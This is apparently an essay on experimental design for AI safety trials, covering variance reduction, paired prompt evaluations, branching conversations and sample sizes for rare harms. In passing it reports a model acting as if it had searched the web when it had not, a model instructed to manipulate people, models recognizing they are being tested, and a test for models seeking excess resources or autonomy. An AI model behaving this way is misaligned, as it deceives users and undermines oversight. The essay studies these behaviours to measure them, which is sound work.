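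Later versions of CUPED adjust for a machine learning model's prediction, which draws on many earlier facts about each user and is more accurate than the metric's past value alone. They use cross-fitting to prevent overfitting. Lasso adjustment works on the same principle with a linear model. Its benefit over the original CUPED depends on how much the other covariates improve the prediction. If last month's score explained 30% of the variance and all 300 covariates together explained 40%, an ideal Lasso would leave 60% of the original variance, compared with 70% for CUPED, a further reduction of one seventh.

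If CUPED adjusts a metric for the same earlier data that SeedFinder balanced, the large-sample theorems imply that SeedFinder does not make the estimate more precise. It can still help with related metrics that the analyst does not adjust.

The third tool Microsoft recommends is a retrospective A/A analysis, which is done after the results are in and compares the two arms on data from before the experiment. In one of Microsoft's examples, a change to how its Edge browser stores some data internally should not have been noticeable to users, but a measure of engagement fell with a p-value of 0.01. If the arms had differed on that measure before the experiment, the fall would probably be a false alarm.

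A developer could misuse this check in a safety trial by looking for earlier imbalances only after an unwelcome result. It will sometimes find one, and could use it to dismiss a real harm. Adjusting for the earlier data in every analysis, under a plan fixed in advance, corrects for imbalances whether they make the result look better or worse.

### Users who arrive during the trial

SeedFinder can balance only users whose data are available when it chooses the seed. Statsig notes that the seed also assigns users who arrive later, but their assignment is effectively random with respect to the balancing metric. Suppose half of the 4,000 users join after the split. Rerandomization on the five covariates then lowers the variance of the estimate by about 15% instead of 29%, assuming the covariates predict the outcome equally well for both halves.

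Gradual launches cause a similar problem. Microsoft describes exposing a change to 1% of users, then 5%, then 10%, to limit the damage if something goes wrong. Statsig warns that its seed search balances the whole target population, and that sampling from that population can bring the imbalance back. If a developer balances the whole population and then runs the trial on a random tenth of it, about 90% of the usual variance of the imbalance returns. To prevent this, the developer can choose the tenth first and then search for a seed that balances it.

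Sequential rerandomization handles late arrivals by assigning them in batches. A developer might collect each week's new users, draw a random assignment for them and redraw until that batch is balanced, leaving earlier assignments unchanged. If every batch meets the same strict rule, the whole trial is about as well balanced as if all users had been rerandomized together under that rule. With five covariates and an acceptance probability of 0.001 in each large batch, v stays at about 0.03. The developer can improve balance further by measuring it across everyone enrolled so far, so that a new batch can offset remaining imbalances from earlier ones. A randomization test must then repeat the same assignment procedure batch by batch.

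Rerandomizing users in sequential batches means delaying the intervention until each batch is full. It also doesn't solve the problem that new users have no earlier scores, so balancing and adjustment can use little more than country, device and subscription plan. The theorems of Zhu and colleagues assume one balance rule for the whole trial and would need to be extended to cover Lasso adjustment after sequential batches.

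### Safeguards that few users see

Many safeguards take effect only in certain conversations. A helpline banner, for example, appears only when a classifier detects signs of a crisis, so most users never see it. Microsoft had the same problem when it added a weather forecast to Bing's search results. The first analysis found no effect because few users had searched for the weather and the rest only added noise.

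Microsoft solved this with counterfactual logging. In the control arm, the system records when it would have shown the forecast, without showing it. The analyst can then restrict the comparison to treated users who saw the forecast and control users who would have seen it.

For a safeguard, analyzing only the users who trigger it can matter far more than adjustment does. Suppose a developer compares a new banner with the old one among the 4,000 users, and the classifier fires for 2% of them. Averaging over all 4,000 shrinks the effect on those 80 users to a fiftieth of its size. The full trial could therefore detect the banner's effect on the people who see it only if that effect were at least about 4.4 standard deviations, which is implausibly large. A comparison of the 80 alone could detect an effect of about 0.63 standard deviations.

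This comparison is valid only if the assignment does not affect which users are included in it. The developer should therefore include each user from the first time the classifier fires, because the first banner may change what they write afterwards.

Rerandomization is of little use with counterfactual logging. Balance among all 4,000 users does little to ensure balance among the 80 who trigger the classifier, and nobody knows beforehand who those 80 will be. The developer could instead assign users in batches as they trigger the classifier, but a person in a crisis cannot wait for a batch to fill. Lasso adjustment is still possible, although 40 users in each arm provide little data for fitting the Lasso.

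### Four trials of AI systems

Trials of AI systems on people have so far used covariates more simply. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (2025), Campellone, Flom and colleagues tested a mental-health chatbot made by their employer, Woebot Health. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured whether Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro could sway people's beliefs and choices. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of ChatGPT by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford ran the companionship trials in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*.

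All four teams recruited participants instead of experimenting on a product's existing users.

| Trial | People | Arms | Did it test a safeguard? | Use of baseline data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot | 160 | 2 | Not separately | Described only |
| Manipulation | 10,101 | 3 in each of nine studies | No | Initial belief defined the outcome |
| ChatGPT use | 981 | 9 | No | Regression on initial scores, age and gender |
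| Companionship, four weeks | 2,028 | 20 | No | Regression on the initial score, where one existed |

**Woebot.** Campellone and colleagues gave 81 US adults a generative AI version of Woebot and 79 a rule-based scripted version for two weeks. They did not stratify the assignment, and reported only descriptive statistics. Satisfaction and users' sense of a bond with the chatbot were similar in the two arms. The generative version described users' problems correctly 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the scripted version.

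Both versions screened users' messages for worrying language. The generative version had further guardrails, including rules against diagnosing or giving medical advice. The team reviewed all 2,207 generated responses and found no violations. However, the trial could not measure the guardrails' effect because nobody used the generative version without them.

No serious adverse events occurred, but the trial excluded people with a recent suicide attempt or a current suicide plan. Even without that exclusion, a harm that affects 2 in 1,000 users would be unlikely to occur among 81 people.

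Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of AI manipulation, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). Participants rated their position from 0 to 100, either read a set of one-sided cards or talked with an AI model, and then rated their position again. The model had the same hidden goal in both AI arms, but the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics in one and not to deceive in the other. The researchers also measured whether people would act on their views, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

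On public policy, both AI arms changed beliefs and willingness to sign a petition more often than the cards did. The two arms did not differ significantly, even though 30.3% of the model's responses contained manipulative tactics in the first and 8.8% in the second. The results varied by subject, and on health the model that was told not to deceive strengthened people's existing beliefs less often than the cards did.

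The researchers compared the arms with odds ratios and chi-squared tests, without adjusting for covariates. They used the initial rating only to classify people by whether the model was arguing for or against their existing view. They then recorded whether each person's belief had strengthened or flipped, so a move from 60 to 61 counted the same as a move from 60 to 100. Regressing the final rating on the initial one would have used the whole scale and probably given more precise estimates. The outcomes also differed between countries in every subject, but the researchers pooled the countries when comparing the arms. Treating each country as a block could have improved precision further.

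**ChatGPT use.** Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the companion paper, adds that the researchers recruited the participants on CloudResearch, paid them $100 and registered the research questions in advance. Each participant used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and had personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

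The first version of the paper reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users, but the revised version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The earlier result may be unreliable partly because the regression controlled for daily time spent with the chatbot, which the assignment influenced. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, and users of the engaging voice averaged 6.16. At equal usage, the regression therefore compares unusually heavy text users with typical voice users. Heavier users tended to be more dependent, so text could look worse even if it had no effect.

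The baseline scores for dependence and problematic use have a similar flaw, because the researchers measured them after participants had used the chatbot for a week. By then the assigned version may already have changed the scores, so adjusting for them could remove part of its effect.

These mistakes would be more likely with a Lasso than with a person choosing covariates by hand, because a Lasso selects whatever predicts the outcome, and usage during the trial predicts dependence well. A developer that draws 300 covariates from its logs should therefore check that all of them were measured before assignment.

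**Companionship.** In the longest of the UK trials, participants talked with an AI model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomized how strongly the model sought a relationship (five levels), whether the conversations were about personal matters or politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. They set the level of relationship-seeking by altering the model's internal activations instead of prompting it. In tests at the most extreme settings, this largely prevented users from getting the model to change its style, which helps ensure that everyone in an arm gets the same treatment.

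Relationship-seeking models increased people's sadness at the end of the week's conversations by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and their reliance on the model by 2.7 points. They had no discernible effect on emotional or social health after four weeks. The researchers classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, and estimated one additional such case for every 23 people who talked with a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. A developer could adopt a relationship-avoiding model as a safeguard, but this trial aimed to study the effects of relationship-seeking behaviour.

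A second trial gave 1,506 other people a single session with the model and also found no effect on emotional or social health. The researchers did not randomize people between the two trials, so differences in outcomes between one session and a month of use may have other causes.

### How much a baseline score explains

In the companionship trial, adjusting for one good covariate made the estimate much more precise. Participants answered the same questions about their emotional health before and after the four weeks, and the analysis adjusted for the first set of answers. The estimated effect of relationship-seeking was 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval of ±0.05. About 1,820 people finished the trial, including roughly 730 with a relationship-seeking model and 730 with a relationship-avoiding one. With groups of this size, the interval would have been about ±0.10 without adjustment,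 so the adjustment removed around three quarters of the variance.

The ChatGPT trial suggests a similar figure. Final loneliness was 0.88 points higher for each additional point of initial loneliness. If initial and final scores had about the same variance, initial scores explain roughly 77% of the variance in final scores.

These figures are far above the R² of 0.4 in the running example and leave little for a Lasso to add, since part of the remaining quarter of the variance is noise in how people answer questionnaires. A recruited trial of well-being can get most of the possible precision by asking its main question before and after the intervention and adjusting for the first answer with ordinary regression. If the sample is as small as Woebot's, the researchers could also rerandomize on the first answer.

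The Lasso is more useful for outcomes that have no baseline value. Participants in the companionship trial, for example, could not have reported their reliance on the model before they first used it. The researchers did have demographic data and 20 answers about attitudes to AI and preferences for it, and they reported that the results held up when they adjusted for demographics and a two-group summary of those answers. A Lasso could have considered each answer separately, but with a few dozen covariates and 2,000 people, ordinary regression would do about as well.

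### The choice of control group

Neither balancing nor adjustment can make up for a poorly chosen control group. Ben Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026) that the measured effect of a chatbot depends on what it replaces. In one experiment he describes, 15 minutes with GPT-3 reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger online, while watching YouTube did not reduce it. The estimated benefit of the chatbot is therefore close to zero if the control group talks to a person instead of watching YouTube.

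Tappin also discusses Therabot, a chatbot for treating mental illness, which improved symptoms in a four-week trial. The control group was on a waiting list, and waiting for treatment can itself make people feel worse.

This problem is smaller for a developer deciding whether to launch a safeguard, because the natural control is the current product. A trial with that control measures the effect of adding the safeguard, which is what the developer needs to know, but it does not establish whether people would be better off without the chatbot.

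### Where the pairing could matter

None of these four trials is reported to have used rerandomization or Lasso adjustment. The trials are examples, not a systematic survey, so an AI trial that combined the two methods may exist. The warning-label experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues and by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested safeguards, but they too took place outside ordinary product use.

Recruited trials usually have too few covariates to need rerandomization combined with Lasso adjustment. A trial on an established product has far more data, but may have so many users that precision is no longer a problem. With a million users, the developer could detect a change in the reliance score of 0.006 standard deviations without any covariates. An ideal adjustment would lower this to 0.004, but few decisions would depend on the difference. Precision can still be a problem for rare harms, because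 even a million users may include few cases.

A business customer may want all its employees to have the same version of a chatbot, so the developer has to randomize whole companies. Microsoft gives the example of 500,000 users who belong to only 5,000 organizations. In its own research, the smallest detectable effect was ten times as large in such experiments as in experiments on individual users. A few very large customers can also unbalance the arms.

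Balancing on size and past use is attractive here. Microsoft also tried matching similar organizations in pairs, but lost more than half of the data because new customers had no partner and the analysis had to drop any organization whose partner did not show up. SeedFinder does not require pairs. In the analysis, combining CUPED with a cap on extreme values helped most. A Lasso might help further with 5,000 organizations but would be risky with 200.

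Combining rerandomization with Lasso adjustment suits a trial on a few thousand existing accounts when the developer has a reason not to enrol more. The intervention may be expensive, such as a follow-up call from a trained counsellor, or the developer may not want to expose many people to an untested model. All the users are known at the start, their logs supply hundreds of covariates, and a 40% reduction in variance is equivalent to adding thousands of users. Most of this gain would come from adjustment. Rerandomization would mainly protect against a poor Lasso fit and make the result harder to manipulate.

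If a safeguard appears in the conversations of only 2% of users, the developer would need a much larger trial. A trial with a million users would include 20,000 for the comparison, enough for a Lasso with 300 covariates. Rerandomizing all million users beforehand would still do little to balance those 20,000.

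## Experiments on prompts

A developer can experiment on prompts instead of users if it wants to know what the model writes rather than how people fare afterwards. It can send each prompt to the model twice, once with the intervention and once without, and see both potential outcomes, whereas a user can go through only one version of a conversation.

Most of the difficulties in the earlier sections disappear when every prompt is in both arms. There is nothing to assign, and the arms match exactly on topic, length, language and every other covariate, including unmeasured ones. Rerandomization and regression adjustment therefore have no imbalance to remove. The remaining uncertainty arises because the developer has only a sample of the prompts that people might send, and because the model may answer the same prompt differently each time.

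### A fall from 10% to 7%

Suppose further safety training lowers the share of harmful replies from 10% to 7%. The two replies to each prompt compare as follows:

| | Harmless after training | Harmful after training |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful before training** | 4% (fixed) | 6% |
| **Harmless before training** | 89% | 1% (newly harmful) |

The developer can afford 1,000 runs of the model. If it splits 1,000 prompts at random between the two versions, the standard error of the difference is

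√(0.10 × 0.90/500 + 0.07 × 0.93/500) ≈ 0.018.

If it runs 500 prompts through both versions, only the prompts whose label changes add to the variance, and the standard error is

√((0.04 + 0.01 − 0.03²)/500) ≈ 0.010.

The 95% interval is 3 ± 3.5 percentage points with the split and 3 ± 1.9 with the pairs, so only the paired interval excludes zero. The split would need about 3,200 runs to give an equally narrow interval.

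Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing whenever two models answer the same questions. Pairing reduces the variance of the estimated difference by twice the covariance between the two scores. Here the scores have a correlation of about 0.7, because a prompt that draws a harmful reply from one version often draws one from the other. If the scores were unrelated, paired and unpaired comparisons would be equally precise, so pairing normally loses no precision.

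The pairs also show how much the effect varies between prompts, the term Neyman had to leave out of the variance. The developer can read the newly harmful replies to find out what the training made worse, whereas a trial on users would show only the net fall of 3 points.

### Which prompts and which replies

The interval of ±1.9 points applies to the wider population that the 500 prompts represent. If the developer cared only about those 500, and the model always gave the same replies, the fall of 3 points would be exact. *New Report*, a summary of guidance from the US standards agency NIST, calls accuracy on the wider population generalized accuracy and accuracy on the fixed set benchmark accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. A developer that wants to predict behaviour after launch needs the wider interval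 and prompts that resemble real use, because the standard error does not account for a badly chosen set of prompts.

Replies also vary from run to run. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on tests of correctness. At ordinary settings, randomness in the answers usually contributed more to the paired error than the choice of questions. Wang's rule of thumb is that the paired variance per question is about p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers. If harmful replies followed the same rule, two runs of an unchanged model with a 10% harm rate would disagree on about 9% of prompts.

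The example has only 5% disagreement, so it assumes unusually consistent replies. Under Wang's rule, the paired standard error would be about 0.013, well below 0.018. The results for some of the "fixed" and "newly harmful" prompts would also have changed by chance, and the developer would have to rerun the prompts to find out which.

### Repeated replies and related prompts

Averaging several replies to each prompt reduces this randomness. In Miller's framework, with *n* prompts and *K* replies per prompt from each version, the variance of the difference is

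(ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₀²/K)/n.

Here ω² is the variance of the true effect across prompts, and σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances of replies to the same prompt, averaged over prompts, with and without the intervention. More replies per prompt shrink only the last two terms, while more prompts shrink all three. So for a fixed number of runs, it is best to use many prompts with one reply to each.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found the same on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a design that spent the same budget first on new questions and then on new wordings.

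Repeats make sense when prompts are scarce, for instance because clinicians wrote them. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the standard error of a typical difference between models at 6 percentage points without pairing, 4 with pairing, and 1 to 2 with pairing and averaging over repeats. Miller warns against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its replies are, to get the same benefit. This changes the behaviour under study, and it can turn randomness that repeats would average out into differences between prompts, which repeats can't average out.

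Related prompts cause the opposite problem, an interval that is too narrow. Five paraphrases of one question carry less information than five separate questions. Write dᵢ for the difference between the two replies to prompt *i*, and d̄ for its average. Miller's standard error for related prompts first adds up the deviations within each group *c*:

SE = (1/n) √( Σ_c [Σ_{i in c} (dᵢ − d̄)]² ).

If the prompts in a group tend to deviate in the same direction, the sum of their deviations is large, and so is the clustered standard error. Miller calculated this standard error for Anthropic models on three public tests. It was three times the uncorrected standard error on DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, and nearly twice the uncorrected one on MGSM, which contains each problem in several languages.

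The table applies all this to the example. It assumes that half of the paired variance comes from randomness in the replies, and that differences within a group of related prompts have a correlation of 0.5.

| Design | Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts split between the versions | 1,000 | 0.018 |
| 500 prompts in both versions | 1,000 | 0.010 |
| The same, but as 100 groups of five paraphrases | 1,000 | 0.017 |
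| 500 prompts in both versions, four replies each | 4,000 | 0.008 |
| 2,000 prompts in both versions | 4,000 | 0.005 |

Using paraphrases in place of separate prompts would cancel almost the whole benefit of pairing.

### Comparing versions of a model

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, combined pairing, repeats and grouped prompts. One test measures whether a model seeks more resources or autonomy than its task requires. It has 30 questions with six paraphrases each, and every version of the model answers all 180 prompts twice. Kaplan compared versions prompt by prompt and resampled whole questions to compute confidence intervals.

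In A/A comparisons, two sets of replies from the same version typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance.

To create a known change, Kaplan trained models on medical advice, some of it harmful. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, Qwen3.5-9B trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful gave 30 percentage points fewer aligned answers on this test than a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning on, the difference was 1.2 points and not significant. A paired comparison therefore holds only for the settings in which the developer ran it. Kaplan also found that the unmodified model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so both versions should run on the same servers at the same time.

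OpenAI has tested models on real conversations instead of questions written for the test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations and used a grader to estimate how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after launch.

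The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 comparable cases where the real rate changed by at least half. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused failures before, were correct in 7. But for GPT-5.4, forecasts of the rates themselves were no more accurate overall than assuming no change.

The worst forecast was of how often the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. It was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most such errors to differences between the test system and the live product. A developer that compared the old model's logged replies with newly generated ones would mistake these differences for an effect of the intervention. To avoid this, the developer should generate both sets of replies afresh in the same system.

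Real conversations also reduce the risk that the model behaves differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. A GPT-5.2 detector classified about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the examples from traditional evaluations.

Researchers outside the company can do something similar with public data, as in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026). Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The rates of misbehaviour mostly fell within a factor of 11 of those in ChatGPT. These estimates are too imprecise for forecasting a rate but can still help rank models. They also ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that Anthropic's auditing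 tool Petri had also scored, the two rankings were nearly identical (rank correlation 0.97), even though Petri uses invented scenarios.

### Branching a conversation

A developer can also test a safeguard that acts in the middle of a conversation. The developer copies the conversation up to one message, applies the safeguard in one copy and continues both.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) did this with simulated users. A language model played people with conditions such as depression or psychosis and tried to provoke unsafe replies from nine chatbots. A second model rated how concerning each reply was, from 1 to 10. When a reply in a conversation first scored 7 or more, the researchers created two branches at that point, for 482 pairs in all.

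In one experiment, the researchers replaced the user's preceding message with a calmer version, which made the chatbot's next reply much less concerning. For comparison, they also generated a new reply to the original message. They had selected unusually bad replies, so a second attempt would probably have scored as less concerning even if nothing had changed.

In the other experiment, they replaced the concerning reply itself with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The safer branch remained less concerning over the next five turns, and the gap did not shrink detectably. This is evidence that correcting a single reply can have a lasting effect, at least with simulated users.

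Looking only at the next reply can miss harm that builds up over a conversation. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, gave three models 132 harmful goals, first as single requests and then spread over several messages from a simulated user. The harm score rose from 0% to 14% for GPT-5-mini and from 10% to 86% for Llama-3.1-8B. But simulating more than one turn did not meaningfully improve the forecasts of Williams and colleagues, probably because few ordinary users pursue a harmful goal step by step.

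Branching also misses anything the safeguard would have changed earlier in the conversation, because the shared opening comes from a conversation without the safeguard. This kind of mismatch was fairly small in the GPT-5.4 forecasts, where replacing the older model's conversations with GPT-5.4's own changed no rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. Agents are harder to branch because their next step depends on files and websites that may have changed. Williams and colleagues had a model imitate tool responses for OpenAI's coding agent. Once the imitator had the original code and records of earlier responses, another model could no longer distinguish its output from real output.

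### When prompts still need randomization

In live traffic, the user sees only one reply. The developer can generate an alternative reply in the background and compare the texts, but it cannot observe how the user would have responded to the alternative. If the outcome is the user's next message, their rating or whether they call a helpline, the developer has to randomize and faces the same problem as in trials on people. It should assign whole conversations or users, because each reply influences the user's later prompts.

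Using human raters is a weaker reason to split prompts between arms. With 1,000 ratings, rating both replies to 500 prompts still gives a more precise estimate than rating one reply to each of 1,000 prompts. But a rater who has just read one reply may judge the second differently, so the developer should give the two replies to different raters or randomize their order.

Splitting the prompts between versions becomes necessary when a person has to take part in the conversation. Suppose clinicians act out 200 written scenarios with a chatbot, and each session takes an hour. A clinician who repeats a scenario knows what to expect, and a second clinician would double the cost and play it differently. The developer can instead assign 100 scenarios to each version. Because all the scenarios exist beforehand, the developer can rerandomize the assignment. If some scenarios are variants of one another,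 it can treat each set of variants as a block and divide it between the versions.

### Topic labels and embeddings as covariates

Prompts have no account age or past usage, so their covariates have to come from the text. The simplest are labels for topic, language or type of request. The developer can also use an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a language model computes from a text, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The developer should base either kind of covariate only on text written before the assignment, not on the whole conversation.

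The Lasso works better with labels than with embeddings. If harmful replies occur mostly on a few topics, a few labels carry most of the information, so sparsity is plausible. In an embedding, the same information is usually spread over many numbers, none of which has a clear meaning.

Suppose 4,000 prompts are split evenly between two versions, and an embedding of 768 uncorrelated numbers explains 20% of the outcome's variance, with each number contributing equally. Each coefficient is then about 0.016 standard deviations, less than its standard error of 0.022, so the Lasso would discard nearly all of them. Ordinary regression on all 768 numbers would keep them but add so much noise that the variance of the estimated effect would fall by only about 1%. Rerandomizing to balance all 768 would achieve less than a fifth of the possible reduction, even at an acceptance probability of 0.001.

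A better approach is to train a model on earlier prompts to predict the probability of a harmful reply from the embedding, then use this risk score as a single covariate. The score could capture most of the 20%, and it is also an obvious choice for the balance rule. With only 200 scenarios, it would be much safer than a Lasso on hundreds of covariates.

Principal components may not work here either, because they ignore the outcome. *BoRP* (2026), which predicts user satisfaction from a language model's internal states, notes that the directions of greatest variation in these states often track the topic rather than satisfaction. It therefore uses 700 expert-scored conversations to find the directions most closely related to satisfaction.

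*AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding AI predictions to an ordinary regression as covariates. As with CUPED, the reduction in variance depends on the squared correlation between the prediction and the outcome, and in large samples a useless prediction does no harm. For yes-or-no outcomes, the paper recommends using the predicted probability rather than a yes-or-no guess.

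In three applications the gains were "real if modest", and they were larger when the data contained a lot of text, which is encouraging for experiments on prompts. But Arbour and colleagues also cite a review of 50 medical trials in which adjustment typically reduced the variance by 13% for continuous outcomes and only 5% for yes-or-no outcomes. Some predictions are useless, and in a case study in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), a language model's score, based largely on people's criminal records, had a correlation of −0.023 with the outcome.

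### Stretching a small set of human labels

Covariates have another use even when every prompt is in both arms. Suppose the developer runs 10,000 prompts through both versions and a grader labels all 20,000 replies, but people can check only the pairs of replies to 500 randomly chosen prompts. The human labels alone give an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 0.010. The grader's labels may be biased, but they can make that estimate more precise.

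The method is called prediction-powered inference. For each prompt, let Z be the difference between the two replies according to people, and g the difference according to the grader. The formula in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) can be rearranged as

estimate = Z̄ − λ(ḡ_labelled − ḡ_unlabelled).

This is regression adjustment again, with the grader's label as the covariate. The imbalance is now between the prompts that people checked and those they did not. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, no matter how poor the grader is, because people checked a random sample.

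The choice of λ affects precision. Suppose the grader mislabels 3% of replies at random. Only 5% of prompts have a real difference between their replies, so many of the differences the grader finds are errors. With λ = 1, the standard error is 0.0113, compared with 0.0099 without the grader, so the developer would do better to ignore the grader. With the best value of λ, about 0.43, the standard error falls to 0.0076, as if people had checked about 840 prompts instead of 500. Arbour and colleagues show that, in general, full correction (λ = 1) helps only if the slope in a regression of the true outcome on the prediction is at least one half. Estimating the slope from the data avoids the problem in large samples.

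Graders can be much less reliable on subtle judgements. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people 68% of the time about which of two chatbot replies was better. If each option wins about half the time, this agreement rate implies a correlation of about 0.37, which would reduce the variance by at most 13%.

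## How rare the harms are, and what that does to precision

In the running example, the harm affects 2 users in 1,000. This rate determines how large a trial the developer needs and how much covariates can help. The rate is invented, but AI companies have published figures to compare it with.

### Published rates

The estimates of suicidal intent and of psychosis or mania among ChatGPT's weekly users come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and it gives lower figures for messages. All of these figures count signs, whether or not harm occurred.

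In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for effects on the user. They had Claude models rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, mainly for their potential to distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. A conversation had severe potential to distort beliefs if, for example, the chatbot confirmed a delusion. In conversations with moderate or severe potential, they also looked for evidence that the harm had happened. Some users had acted on conspiracy theories that the chatbot had endorsed, and others regretted sending messages that it had written for them.

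Williams and colleagues counted the model's own bad replies, using about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 from March 2026.

| Source | What it counts | Share | Harm or sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weekly users with signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | Sign |
| | Weekly users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | Sign |
| | Weekly users with signs of heightened attachment | 0.15% | Sign |
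| | Messages with signs of psychosis or mania | 0.01% | Sign |
| | Messages with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | Sign |
| | Messages with signs of heightened attachment | 0.03% | Sign |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | Risk of harm |
| | Conversations with evidence of distorted beliefs | 0.048% | Harm |
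| | Conversations with evidence of distorted actions | 0.018% | Harm |
| Williams and colleagues | Replies that encourage harmful dependency | 0.032% | Model's behaviour |
| | Replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 0.005% | Model's behaviour |
| | Replies that give unsafe help with self-harm | 0.004% | Model's behaviour |

The trial needs a rate of harm per user, which none of these figures provides. The two harm rates from Sharma and colleagues come closest, but they are probably too low. A person who acts on bad advice may never return to the chat to mention it, and the initial screening missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. All three sources also depend on automated labels, whose errors matter more when the harm is rare.

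Converting a rate per conversation into a rate per user requires knowing how the cases cluster among users. Suppose each user has 100 conversations during the trial and 0.048% of conversations show distorted beliefs. If the cases were spread at random, 4.7% of users would have at least one, but if each affected user had 20, only 0.24% would be affected. The invented rate of 2 in 1,000 users is therefore plausible for a trial lasting some months, but the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

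Hospital cases measure harm more directly. Dolan (2026) reports in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* that 61% of the patients at one large medical center whose psychosis involved a chatbot were in their first episode of psychosis. Converting this share of patients into a rate per user would require knowing how many chatbot users the center's patients represent.

### How many users the trial needs

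Of the eight cases expected among the 4,000 users, an intervention that halves the risk would prevent two, leaving four in the control arm and two in the treated arm. The true effect is then a fall of 0.001, and the standard error of the estimate is

√(0.002 × 0.998/2,000 + 0.001 × 0.999/2,000) ≈ 0.0012.

An intervention that prevents half of all harms moves the estimate by only about 0.8 standard errors. In roughly 27% of such trials, the treated arm would have at least as many cases as the control arm. The chance of a significant result at the 5% level is about 13%, though this figure relies on a normal approximation that is doubtful with so few cases.

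The usual formula for the number of users per arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²,

where p₀ and p₁ are the rates of harm without and with the intervention. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The table applies the formula to the invented rate and to two of the published ones.

| Rate without the intervention | To detect a halving | To detect a 25% cut | To detect a 10% cut |
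|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 1,000 (running example) | 23,500 | 110,000 | 740,000 |
| 0.048% (evidence of distorted beliefs) | 98,000 | 460,000 | 3.1 million |
| 0.0037% (unsafe help with self-harm) | 1.3 million | 5.9 million | 40 million |

The last two rows give numbers of conversations and replies. A trial that randomizes by user would need more of both than the table shows, because outcomes from the same user's conversations are correlated.

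When a harm is rare, the number of cases a trial needs hardly depends on the harm's rate. Detecting a halving of the rate takes about 47 cases in the control arm and half as many in the treated arm, whether the harm affects one user in 500 or one in 50,000. Detecting a 10% cut takes about 1,500 cases in the control arm. To detect a halving, the developer could therefore run the trial until about 70 cases have occurred across both arms, instead of guessing the rate to set the number of users in advance.

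This would be a useful precaution, because the rates can change quickly from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues found that replies encouraging harmful dependency rose from 12.6 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 32.1 with GPT-5.4, far more than chance would explain. Replies giving unsafe help with self-harm fell from 5.0 to 3.7 per 100,000. That looks like a cut of a quarter, but with about 200,000 conversations for the older model and 700,000 for the newer one, it is less than one standard error. (Nobody randomized users between the two models, so other changes could also have contributed.)

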